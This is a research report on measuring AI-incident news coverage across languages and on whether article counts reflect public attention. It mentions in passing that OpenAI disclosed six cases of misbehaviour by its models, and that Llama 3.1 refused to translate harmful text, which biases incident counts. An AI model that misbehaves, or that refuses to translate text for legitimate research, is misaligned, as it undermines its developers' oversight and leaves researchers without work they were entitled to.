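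A wildcard at the end of a word doesn't help when the beginning changes. Arabic attaches "the" and some prepositions to the front of a noun, and "to" and "the" merge into a new form. A search for the usual Arabic term, which begins with *al-*, so misses "to artificial intelligence", which begins with *lil-*. Ibibio, a language with about 3.7 million speakers in southern Nigeria, adds prefixes to verbs. *Ibom NLP* (Kalejaiye, Beyene and colleagues, 2025) gives the example *ami ñ-ka ufokñwed* ("I am going to school"), where the verb is *ka*. Searching for stems would catch these forms but would also return more false matches.

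Some languages are also written in more than one script. Serbian newspapers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) lists Central Kanuri and Tamasheq twice each, once per script. A Hindi journalist can refer to AI in at least four ways: the Hindi term *kritrim buddhimatta*, the English phrase in Hindi letters, the names of the letters A and I in Hindi letters, or "AI" in Latin letters.

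Some other languages have no settled term for artificial intelligence. Swahili writers use *akili bandia*, *akili mnemba* and *akili unde*, and *bandia* on its own means "fake". A search list with only one of these three terms would miss coverage from outlets that use the others.

Borrowed English words make the search easier, since "deepfake" and "chatbot" appear unchanged in many languages that use the Latin alphabet. But searching for these words probably misses more stories by local crime reporters, who may write "fake video" instead, than by technology reporters.

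Abbreviations are the worst search terms. *Ai* is a form of "have" in French, "to the" in Italian and "who" in Vietnamese. Hungarian abbreviates AI as MI, but *mi* also means "we" or "what". Requiring capital letters removes most of these matches, except in headlines printed entirely in capitals.

### BENI's keywords in ten languages

Nabil (2026), in *BENI Global 10*, describes a careful attempt to translate a keyword list. The project collects economic news, which is an easier subject than AI because most languages have an established word for inflation, such as *enflasyon* in Turkish or *mfumuko wa bei* in Swahili. It started with 32 Bangla keywords and extended them to nine other languages:

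1. A native speaker translated each keyword.
2. A second native speaker translated it back into Bangla to check that the meaning had survived.
3. They tried it on 100 headlines and removed terms that caused false matches, such as "bank" in articles about rivers.
4. The list was final when both speakers agreed on it.

The resulting lists have between 25 and 32 terms. They matched over 10% of the articles in Bangla and Turkish, but a much lower share in Hindi, Filipino and Urdu. Nabil says the rates are low because those three sources derive from Wikipedia, which contains few news stories. Yet the same paper describes the Hindi and Urdu source as a collection from a news aggregator, and the Filipino source as articles from four news outlets. If that description is right, the keywords may be missing economic news or those outlets may publish less of it, and the match rate alone can't show which.

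The totals are also a poor basis for comparing languages, because BENI capped each language at 100,000 articles. Swahili has 7,223 articles and Vietnamese has 100,000, which is less than 1% of the Vietnamese articles available.

Nabil reports that the keywords average 89% precision and 92% recall over the ten languages, but doesn't give figures for each language. Recall could be 96% in nine languages and 56% in the tenth. The check covered 200 articles per language, which is too few to measure recall where relevant articles are rare. If 1% of a source's articles concern the economy, a random sample of 200 will contain about two of them.

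BENI's program also matches keywords inside longer words. This is fairly safe for "inflation", but searching for "AI" the same way would select every English article containing the word "said".

### Translating everything into English

After the keyword search, a researcher could translate the matching articles into English and apply an English filter, which needs no labelled examples in the original language. But the filter can't recover anything the translation loses. If the translation turns "driverless taxi" into "taxi", for example, an article about an AI incident would read like a report of an ordinary crash.

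The most direct test of translating text before classifying it used toxic comments rather than news. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared this approach with classifying the original text in 17 languages. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages when no classifier had been trained on similar text in the same language, but in only three of seven when one had. Translation had a larger advantage in languages with more text on the web and better translation software, so it helped least where labelled examples are scarcest.

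*No One Fits All* (2026) seems to contradict this result. It found that for general knowledge questions in low-resource languages, translation worked better than prompting a language model in the original language. Both results could be correct, because the studies compared translation with different alternatives. A poor translation may still help a language model that barely handles the original language, but add little for a small classifier trained on many languages.

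For some languages, translation into English is too poor to rely on. Kalejaiye and colleagues had native speakers rate translations by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100. The average score was 51 for Efik, 17 for Ibibio and 9 for Anaang, three related languages in southern Nigeria.

Language models may also refuse to translate harmful text. *Translate, then Detect* reports this problem with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and found that further training on translation reduced the refusals. Refusals could bias a count of AI incidents, since reports about sexual deepfakes or chatbots that encouraged suicide are among the most likely to trigger them.

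### One classifier for many languages

Researchers can also take a multilingual model such as XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained on text in 100 languages, and fine-tune it on labelled articles in one or more of those languages. Kuzman and Ljubešić tested this on four European languages with relatively few resources, using 17 news topics and about 300 test articles per language. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Each fine-tuned model was trained on 5,000 articles that GPT-4o had labelled.

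| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on all four | Best model trained on one other language | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 0.701 | 0.707 | 0.711 | 0.721 |
| Catalan | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.672 | 0.702 |
| Slovenian | 0.736 | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.748 |
| Greek | 0.706 | 0.729 | 0.739 | 0.738 |

A classifier trained only on Croatian scored higher on Greek than one trained on Greek. The two languages have different alphabets and aren't closely related, so the model must have relied on what it had learned before the topic training. The scores look low, but people also disagree about these topics, and scores differ by only a few points between languages.

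MasakhaNEWS is a collection of labelled news articles in 16 languages used in Africa, including English and French. On it, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, got a very different result with a much simpler classifier. Theirs learns which short sequences of letters go with which topic and has no earlier training, so it runs on an ordinary laptop. Some of its F1 scores were:

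| Language | Trained on the same language | Trained only on the other 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Shona | 0.939 | 0.576 |
| Amharic | 0.923 | 0.727 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.888 | 0.888 |
| English | 0.885 | 0.593 |
| Hausa | 0.877 | 0.384 |
| Xhosa | 0.868 | 0.372 |
| Swahili | 0.796 | 0.505 |
| Lingala | 0.715 | 0.669 |
| Tigrinya | 0.666 | 0.430 |

This classifier usually performed poorly without labels in the target language. Nigerian Pidgin was an exception because much of its vocabulary comes from English. Transfer also worked fairly well between Amharic and Tigrinya, which share a script. Vangala and colleagues found that belonging to the same language family wasn't enough on its own when they tried to transfer from Hausa to Somali and Oromo.

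Scores for different languages in MasakhaNEWS aren't directly comparable because the articles and topics differ. Amharic has four topics and Hausa has seven, and choosing among four is easier. The classifier's higher score in Amharic than in English is therefore not evidence that it works better in Amharic.

Judging how accurate a classifier's counts are requires separate figures for precision and recall, and Nabil is unusual in reporting both for each language. An XLM-RoBERTa classifier of economic relevance had 94.5% precision and 95.1% recall in Bangla, and 88.1% and 88.9% in Urdu. In both languages, missed articles and false matches were nearly equal in number, so each count would be within 1% of the number labelled relevant. However, the labels came from the keyword lists, so the scores measure how well the classifier reproduces the keyword search, including its mistakes.

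### Prompting in the original language

The third option is to give a language model the original article and a written definition of an incident. The definition can stay in English. This is the simplest method to set up, and it probably works about as well as the alternatives for languages with plenty of digital text.

SIB-200 tests whether models can identify the topic of a sentence in about 200 languages. The sentences are translations of the same English originals, so scores are easier to compare across languages than those from MasakhaNEWS, but the sentences come from Wikipedia rather than local news. In results compiled by Azime and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled 88% of sentences correctly in the languages of western, northern and southern Europe, 87% in those of South Asia and 75% in those of Africa. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, labelled 85%, 82% and 60% correctly.

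Models of similar size can perform very differently in the same language. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models on SIB-200 in 44 languages. Most scores were good, and Qwen3-14B's lowest F1 in any language was 0.63, but Ministral 3 14B scored only about 0.2 in Amharic. The German study of extreme weather had excellent recall with a Ministral model of the same size, and that result would not have predicted the low score in Amharic.

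Kalejaiye and colleagues extended SIB-200 to four Nigerian languages that neither the original test nor Google Translate covered. The table shows the percentage of 204 test sentences that each method labelled correctly.

| Method | English | Efik | Ibibio | Anaang | Oro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 89.2 | 44.1 | 42.1 | 60.8 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 87.8 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 51.0 |
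| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 examples | 88.7 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 73.5 | 65.2 |
| AfroXLMR-61L, trained on 701 sentences | 90.4 | 71.3 | 66.6 | 69.6 | 66.5 |

In English, these methods are almost equally accurate, so English results alone would give no reason to prefer Gemini to GPT-4.1. In Ibibio, the two models' scores differ by 32 points. Adding twenty labelled examples to the prompt raised Gemini's score in all four languages, including by 14 points in Oro. For a language that models handle poorly, labelling a few examples is therefore a better first step than rewording the prompt.

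### Have recent models closed the gap?

The gap in classifier performance between English and other widely spoken languages has narrowed a lot. Azime and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B scored 23 points lower on topic classification in 14 African languages than in English, while its successor, Gemma 3 27B, scored 13 points lower. GPT-4.1 scored 5 points lower (84.8% compared with 89.7%), and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 2. Gemini did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English.

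These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones should do better. *XLGoBench* (2026) gave models the same algorithmic puzzles in several languages and found that Gemini 3 Flash and other recent models solved nearly all the easy ones in every language.

Errors in the tests can also exaggerate the gap between English and other languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that GPT-5 did 17.6% worse in French than in English on a task it solved almost perfectly in English. French has plenty of digital text, and the paper attributes part of such differences to mistranslated questions and details of scoring. *IndicParam* (2025) is hard to interpret for another reason. GPT-5 scored 45% on questions in eight Indian languages with very little digital text, but it also scored 45% in four better-resourced ones, so the low score may not be a language problem.

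The evidence that a gap remains is still stronger, at least for counting incidents. The 5-point difference for GPT-4.1 is an average over 14 languages, most of them widely spoken. In the four Nigerian languages that benchmarks had overlooked, its accuracy was 40 points lower than in English. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) cites a 2025 study which found that the models it reviewed handled only four African languages with any consistency. Chamisa builds moderation software for African languages and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the study's conclusion fits the low scores for languages outside the main tests.

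Recognising an incident is also harder than recognising a topic, as the errors of RiskNet's filter showed. The closest task in Azime and colleagues' results is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another. GPT-4.1 scored 88.5% on it in English and 67.5% in the African languages, a gap of 21 points, compared with 5 for topic classification. Gaps between languages also appeared in *XLGoBench* as the puzzles became harder. A good topic score in Swahili therefore doesn't establish that a model can find AI incidents in Swahili news.

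### When two counts are comparable

Counts in two languages are comparable only if researchers know the error rates in each language and have corrected for them. If newspapers in two languages each publish 100 incident reports but a filter performs better in one language than in the other, the counts can differ even though the number of reports is the same.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
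| True incident reports | 100 | 100 |
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| Precision | 90% | 70% |
| Reports found | 90 | 50 |
| Irrelevant articles accepted | 10 | 21 |
| **Count** | **100** | **71** |

A chart would show 29% less coverage in language B, although the true numbers are equal. Multiplying each count by precision and dividing by recall gives the true number, 100, for both languages.

Equal counts can also mislead. If precision in language B were 50%, both counts would be 100, but anyone using the selected articles to compare types of harm would be comparing quite different material.

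Upgrading to a better model can produce a false trend. If a new model raised both precision and recall in language B to 80%, the count for that language would go from 71 to 100. Coverage would appear to rise 40% in language B and stay the same in language A. Recent models have improved most in the languages where older ones were weak, so an incident tracker that upgrades its model could easily make AI incidents appear to be spreading to poorer countries.

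The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately the error rates were estimated. If the 50% recall came from a test with 50 incident reports, the true recall could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. The corrected count for language B would then lie between about 78 and 139, even if precision were known exactly.

No major AI incident tracker appears to publish its accuracy by language. The OECD gives no accuracy figures for AIM's current method in any language. The AIID and AIAAIC rely on editors, who can judge the submissions they receive but don't measure how many reports they miss in each language. RiskNet covers English and Chinese, but Zhang and colleagues give one set of accuracy figures for both and don't report how many of their 2,000 test articles were in each language.

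RiskNet's filter labelled 3.5% of the AI-related articles in its English archive as incident reports, compared with 2.1% in OpenNewsArchive, which is Chinese. Chinese newspapers may have devoted less of their AI coverage to incidents, and the archives also cover different years. But the true share could be the same in both. If the false-positive rates were equal, a recall of 76% in English and 37% in Chinese could produce these figures. Zhang and colleagues warn that vocabulary, reporting style and access to sources can differ between languages, but users can't tell from this warning how large the difference is.

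### The least costly adequate check

Researchers can estimate the error rates by having native speakers label a random sample of articles in each language. The labellers should read the original articles, because translation mistakes are among the errors the check has to catch.

The sample has to include articles that the filter rejected. Suppose a keyword search finds 50,000 AI-related articles in language B and the filter accepts 1,000 of them. At 70% precision and 50% recall, 700 of the accepted articles are incident reports, and another 700 are among the 49,000 rejected ones. Labelling 300 accepted articles would measure precision to within about 5 percentage points. Labelling 1,500 rejected articles would find about 21 missed reports, enough to put recall between roughly 41% and 63%. That range is wide, but it would rule out the 90% recall the filter has in language A.

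Vangala and colleagues estimate that one native speaker can label about 500 news articles a day by topic from the headline and opening lines. At that rate, 1,800 articles would take less than four days. Labeling articles for AI incidents would take longer, since the deciding fact may come late in the article, but even two weeks per language is little work for an international monitor.

All labellers need the same written rule, and some articles need two labellers. In BENI, pairs of native speakers reached a kappa of 0.70 to 0.76, depending on the language. Agreement was lowest in Arabic and Urdu, where the speakers often disagreed about political articles that mentioned the economy. A team could also translate 50 borderline articles by hand and give them to the labellers in every language. If the Hindi labellers accepted 30 as incidents and the Turkish labellers accepted 15, the two groups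 would be applying the rule differently and could settle this before labelling the main sample.

Neither the main sample nor the borderline articles would reveal reports that the keyword search missed. To estimate how many it missed, the same native speakers could collect 100 known incident reports in each language from local newspapers and fact-checkers, without using the keyword list, and count how many the list selects. If it selects 95 in English and 60 in Swahili, the researcher should fix the Swahili keywords before improving the filter.

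## Whether article counts measure public attention

A corrected count of incident reports, even one that worked equally well in every language, would still measure only what journalists publish. People often quote such counts to support claims about the public, for example that attention to AI incidents has doubled in a year. That inference needs three premises:

1. The count tracks news coverage of AI incidents.
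2. The coverage reaches people.
3. The people it reaches take notice.

If all three premises are true, the count tracks public attention. The first is false for keyword counts because they mostly track how much journalists write about AI in general. It can be true for a filtered and corrected count, but the other two are about people, so improving the count cannot establish them.

Researchers sometimes infer public attention from article counts without saying so. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) measures "engagement" with AI as the share of each year's news articles that mention it. Over 30 years, that share was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. These figures describe news coverage, and public attention may or may not have followed the same pattern.

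### Coverage, exposure, attention and attitudes

| Concept | Meaning | Common measures |
|---|---|---|
| Media attention | What news outlets publish | Number of articles, or their share of all articles |
| Exposure | What people read, see or hear | Page views, audience figures, surveys of news use |
| Public attention | What people look up, discuss or name as important | Web searches, social media posts, surveys |
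| Attitudes | What people think of it | Surveys |

This report takes the terms "media attention" and "public attention" from *What We Read, What We Search* (Kwak, An and colleagues, 2018), which measured the first with news coverage and the second with web searches. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) divides attitudes to AI into how people interpret its role, whether they approve of it, whether they would use it and whether they trust it. It reviewed 251 studies of public views on AI, of which nearly 60% used surveys and 3.2% analysed the news.

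Exposure, attention and concern are separate stages, and a person can reach one without reaching the next. Somebody who hears a radio item about a chatbot lawsuit and soon forgets it has been exposed to the story without giving it much attention. Attention may also come without concern, as when somebody searches for "deepfake" after a scandal because he wants to make one.

### Does the coverage reach people?

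News still has a large audience. According to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), a Reuters Institute survey across 48 markets found that 52% of people get news from television and 51% from news websites and apps. Another 2026 finding, that 54% get news from social media and video networks, may still be consistent with a large audience for journalism, because many posts repeat or link to something a journalist reported. An article can therefore reach people who never open it.

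A count gives an article with a million readers the same weight as one with 50. The average audience per article can also change. Press Gazette (2026) reports that the share of people interested in news fell from 70% to 37% in the UK between 2015 and 2026, and from 67% to 48% in the US. If the number of incident reports doubles while the average report loses half its readers, total exposure stays the same.

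Page views would be a better measure of public attention than article counts, but they are also becoming less complete. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7%, and only 4% of those users regularly click through to the original source. Someone who learns about an incident from a chatbot's summary has probably benefited from a journalist's work without being counted in the newspaper's audience.

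Article counts are most reliable as a measure of public attention for big stories. If an incident received only one report, many people may not have seen it.

### Agenda-setting and its limits

Agenda-setting research gives the best reason to think people notice what the news covers. In the 1972 study that founded the field, McCombs and Shaw compared coverage of an American presidential campaign with the issues voters in one North Carolina town named as most important. The issues covered most were largely the ones voters named.

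This result concerns the relative importance of issues, so it can't easily be applied to the number of articles. Gallup has long asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and whether they name AI depends partly on prices, wars and elections. If incident reports double in a month when a war starts, AI may well drop down the list. In principle, the share of all news that concerns AI incidents predicts AI's place on the list better than the raw number does, and it also corrects for changes in the size of the archive.

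A match between coverage and public concern also doesn't show which came first, because editors can see what people click on and share, and they assign reporters accordingly. The research mostly deals with broad issues, and someone who names AI as an important problem may be thinking about her job and may never have heard of a specific incident.

News coverage should have more influence on subjects that people have little personal experience with. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* applies this argument to AI because the technology is new to ordinary citizens. That was more convincing a few years ago. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) found that the share of people in six countries who had ever used a standalone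 generative AI system rose from 40% to 61% in a year. These people can judge a chatbot for themselves. The argument still applies to systems that people rarely see, such as those that score loan applications or predict crime.

### News compared with searches and posts

Several studies, mostly on subjects other than AI, have compared the amount of news coverage with what people search for or post. The result that most favours using article counts to measure public attention concerns Ebola in the United States. According to Kwak and colleagues, Towers and colleagues found that news coverage was a significant driver of web searches. Towers and colleagues used a Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of another. Ebola suits the agenda-setting argument because very few Americans had any experience of it.

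People also react quickly. Weeks and Southwell studied the false rumour that Barack Obama was secretly a Muslim, and found that coverage and searches were most strongly correlated on the day of publication. With lags this short, monthly data can't show whether coverage or public attention changed first.

In a much broader comparison, Kwak and colleagues looked at which foreign countries each of 193 countries covered in its news and which ones its people looked up on Google between March 2016 and April 2017. Countries that were prominent in the world's news were generally prominent in its searches too, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.66 depending on the measure of prominence.

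Coverage matched searches less well within individual countries. In 63.2% of them, the foreign country that received the most coverage was not the one people searched for most. The United States received the most coverage in 64 countries, but in over half of those, people searched more for another foreign country. The two rankings overlapped more when longer lists were compared, typically sharing one of their top three countries, three of their top five and six of their top ten. Article counts may likewise identify the ten AI topics that interest the public without identifying the main one.

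In *Measuring the Gap Between Media Coverage and Public Information Demand*, Soufan (2026) found a wider gap during the conflict in Lebanon in March 2026. A GDELT search for "Lebanon" returned 11,623 English-language articles, of which 2,428 remained after a relevance filter. Among the remaining articles that fitted one of four subjects, 94.9% were about the conflict and 0.4% about the economy. The corresponding shares of Google searches from within Lebanon were 36.9% and 24.6%. The keyword count overstated relevant coverage nearly fivefold, but even the filtered articles weren't a good guide to what people were looking up.

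The size of Soufan's gap depends on debatable choices, though. Only 6.9% of the filtered articles came from Lebanese outlets, so the people searching were mostly not the articles' audience. He also represented each subject with a single search topic, such as "Lira" for the economy and "Passport" for emigration. People look up exchange rates every day for practical reasons, and different topics could have produced quite different shares.

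Public interest sometimes rises before news coverage does. Pinto, Trevisan and Balenzuela (2022), in *Reconstructing social sensitivity from evolution of content volume in Twitter*, studied six cases of violence against Black and Latino Americans that became prominent in 2020, including the murder of George Floyd. They measured public interest by counting tweets that named the victim, and coverage by counting such tweets from 29 large news accounts. Interest grew faster than coverage at the start of each case. It also predicted coverage better than coverage predicted interest.

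They explained the pattern with a model in which people become interested either through the news or because enough other people already are:

change in p = γ × (−p + e × C + (1 − e) × S)

Here p is public interest, C is coverage, S is the share of people whom the current level of interest would draw in, and γ sets the speed of change. The exposure parameter e is the weight on coverage. When interest stops changing, p = e × C + (1 − e) × S. The best-fitting values of e ranged from 0.25 to 0.47 and averaged about 0.4. With e at 0.4, coverage at half its peak (0.5) and S at 0.9, interest would be 0.74. Public interest can therefore stay high after much of the coverage has gone.

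The exact value of e deserves little weight, because the model includes a flexible curve for how sensitive the public is, and that curve can fit whatever variation coverage doesn't explain. The result also may not generalize, since Twitter users aren't the whole public and these cases provoked mass protests. An AI incident with the same emotional force, such as a child's death after conversations with a chatbot, might spread in a similar way, but a faulty credit score probably wouldn't.

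For AI itself, the evidence is much thinner. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, built an index of American interest in AI from Google searches for 20 terms between 2014 and 2023. The index had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of people who told Pew Research Center they had heard a lot about AI, but the comparison used only three survey dates. With three points, two unrelated series would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time.

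Rafe and Das otherwise compared searches with patents rather than news, so their index doesn't test whether article counts measure public attention. It does show how much the way such an index is built matters. They used the strongest common pattern in the 20 series, which accounted for 58.8% of the variation. A second pattern, which accounted for 13.1%, separated the later surge in searches about generative AI and its governance from earlier interest. An index based on the first pattern alone may therefore understate interest during the period that matters most for AI incidents.

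Search data on AI also include many searches by people who type "ChatGPT" into Google just to open it, a problem that Ebola data don't have. The OECD's note on *Google Trends Data* describes the data as a measure of public interest in a topic, but interest in using a product is different from interest in the harm it does. A search count can therefore overstate attention to incidents for much the same reason that a keyword count overstates coverage of them.

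### What surveys show about awareness and concern

Surveys avoid this problem by asking people directly. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the percentage of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
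| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. That fits the agenda-setting account, since news coverage of AI increased sharply, but millions of people also tried a chatbot for the first time, which could also explain the rise. Concern has hardly changed since then, even though the AI Incident Database recorded 55% more incidents in 2025 than in 2024, so the increase in incidents would have been a poor predictor of public concern.

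The flat total also hides opposite changes by age group. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. A single national count of articles can't explain both changes. The age groups may follow different news, but they also differ in how they use AI and how they expect it to affect their working lives.

Steady levels of concern don't prove that attention stayed the same. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer in 2026 even if she had become much more worried. The question also covers all aspects of AI in daily life, not just incidents. In the same 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and that worry doesn't depend on hearing about incidents.

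Questions about awareness come closer to measuring attention. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how much they feel they know about AI. The share answering "a great deal" or "a good amount" was 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026. But people may follow the subject more closely and still feel no better informed, particularly when the technology changes so fast.

Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asks how much people have "heard, read, or seen" about AI. This is a sensible way to measure exposure, but it doesn't separate newspapers from advertisements, TikTok videos and conversations at work, so even a large increase in reported exposure wouldn't show that news coverage had caused it.

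More AI articles don't necessarily mean more worry, because the increase could consist largely of good news. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen cites a 2018 study of British news in which nearly 60% of AI articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive coverage. Most of that research predates the boom in generative AI, and the tone may have changed since.

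### Do incidents change what people think?

To find out whether an incident changed attitudes, researchers would need to ask the same question shortly before and after it. No such study of a well-known AI incident seems to exist. The closest is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, was 50% before the event and 70% afterwards.

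People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more (a correlation of −0.38). If news of incidents works similarly, the first few incidents a person hears about should have the most effect, which could help explain why concern levelled off after 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend, and a median starting estimate of 50% suggests that many were already worried. A talk also presents a long argument, whereas most people see only a headline about an incident.

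Polls from 2026 provide a rough comparison. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. In September, the month OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by its models, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked whether AI was developing too fast, and 64% said it was (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

These polls don't show that the public had calmed down, because the pollsters used different wording, and YouGov got a lower figure only three weeks after its first poll. In its poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, which implies about 65% overall. The six-point difference between YouGov's two similar questions is as large as many effects that a researcher might attribute to an incident.

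Annual surveys are more consistent but can detect only large changes. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for its June survey. If the previous year's margin was similar, the margin for the year-to-year change is about 2.5 points. An incident that changed the minds of 2% of American adults, or more than five million people, could easily go undetected. So could one that alarmed people in July but was forgotten by the following June.

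### Why the overcount doesn't carry over to attention

Keyword searches overstate the number of incident reports roughly tenfold in RiskNet's labelled sample. That ratio compares two article counts, so it doesn't show how far keyword searches overstate public attention. Attention is measured in other units, such as searches, minutes of reading or the number of people who remember the event, and no fixed rate converts article counts into any of these.

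Even for exposure, the ratio depends on which articles people read. Suppose a search returns 100 articles, and 10 of them are incident reports. One article has a million readers and each of the other 99 has 1,000.

| | Most-read article is an incident report | Most-read article is a product launch |
|---|---|---|
| Overcount in articles | 10 | 10 |
| Readings of all selected articles | 1,099,000 | 1,099,000 |
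| Readings of incident reports | 1,009,000 | 10,000 |
| Overcount in readings | 1.09 | 110 |

If almost nobody read the irrelevant articles, they hardly affect a measure of public attention. If they drew far more readers than the incident reports, the keyword search exaggerates exposure to incidents far more than it exaggerates coverage. The effect of the filter's errors also depends on readership. A filter that misses a quarter of incident reports but catches every widely read one loses very little of what the public saw.

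Real audiences are probably less lopsided than this, but a few stories may well account for most of the attention that AI incidents receive. Coverage is already uneven, and readers can concentrate on a few of the best-covered incidents. A researcher interested in attention might learn more by studying a year's 20 most prominent incidents in detail than by improving the count of the rest.

### Incidents that people follow outside the news

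Article counts can also understate attention. Millions of people might watch a video of a delivery robot knocking over a pensioner before any newspaper mentions it. Some incidents may spread only through private messages or phone-in programmes on local radio. As people move from news websites to social media, the same number of articles may correspond to a different amount of attention, even in one country.

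Comparisons between countries are especially prone to this error. DW Akademie's *AI in the media Kenya and South Africa* (2026) describes AI as a largely underexplored topic for journalism in the two countries. Reporters there say editors often resist their AI and technology stories, possibly in part because the editors fear AI's effect on media jobs. The number of AI articles then depends on the views of a few editors, so a low number is poor evidence that Kenyans or South Africans aren't interested in AI.

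Adding social media posts to the count helps only somewhat. Platforms recommend some posts to millions of people and others to almost nobody, automated accounts can inflate the totals, and researchers can't see private groups. The news accounts that Pinto and colleagues tracked post on the same platform as the public, so "public" posts can include the media's own. Researchers would have to separate the two before asking which came first.

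### Testing a claim about attention

Researchers who have only article counts can make claims about media attention, as long as they call it that. To support a claim about public attention, they need a measure of what people did or noticed, from the same country and period as the coverage. Soufan's comparison of foreign articles with Lebanese searches shows why the countries should match.

A reasonable design would start with a list of incidents, including some that received little coverage, chosen before looking at the search data. For each incident, the researchers would plot the daily number of news reports about it, corrected for the filter's errors, alongside daily searches for terms specific to it. "Robotaxi crash" is a much better search term than "AI", although it will miss people who search for the company's name. The researchers should also report the time lag between coverage and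 searches, and whether the result holds with different search terms.

Google Trends reports relative search interest, not the number of searches. It sets the highest value in each request to 100 and scales the rest accordingly, so a value of 50 in one request may represent far more searches than a value of 50 in another. Researchers can compare topics by putting them in the same request, as Soufan did. Kwak and colleagues instead joined two periods by making them overlap on one day and rescaling both so that the values on that day matched.

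A survey could then ask whether people had heard of each incident. Some respondents will say yes to anything, so the list should include an invented incident. The Rogan-Gladen formula for correcting a filter's count can also correct the survey result. Suppose 40% claim to have heard of the real incident and 10% of the invented one. If everyone who had heard of the real incident says so, and the others claim to know it as often as they claim to know the invented one, the true share is (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10), or about 33%. The invented incident needs to be as plausible as the real one, and as similar as possible in subject, or the correction will be too small.
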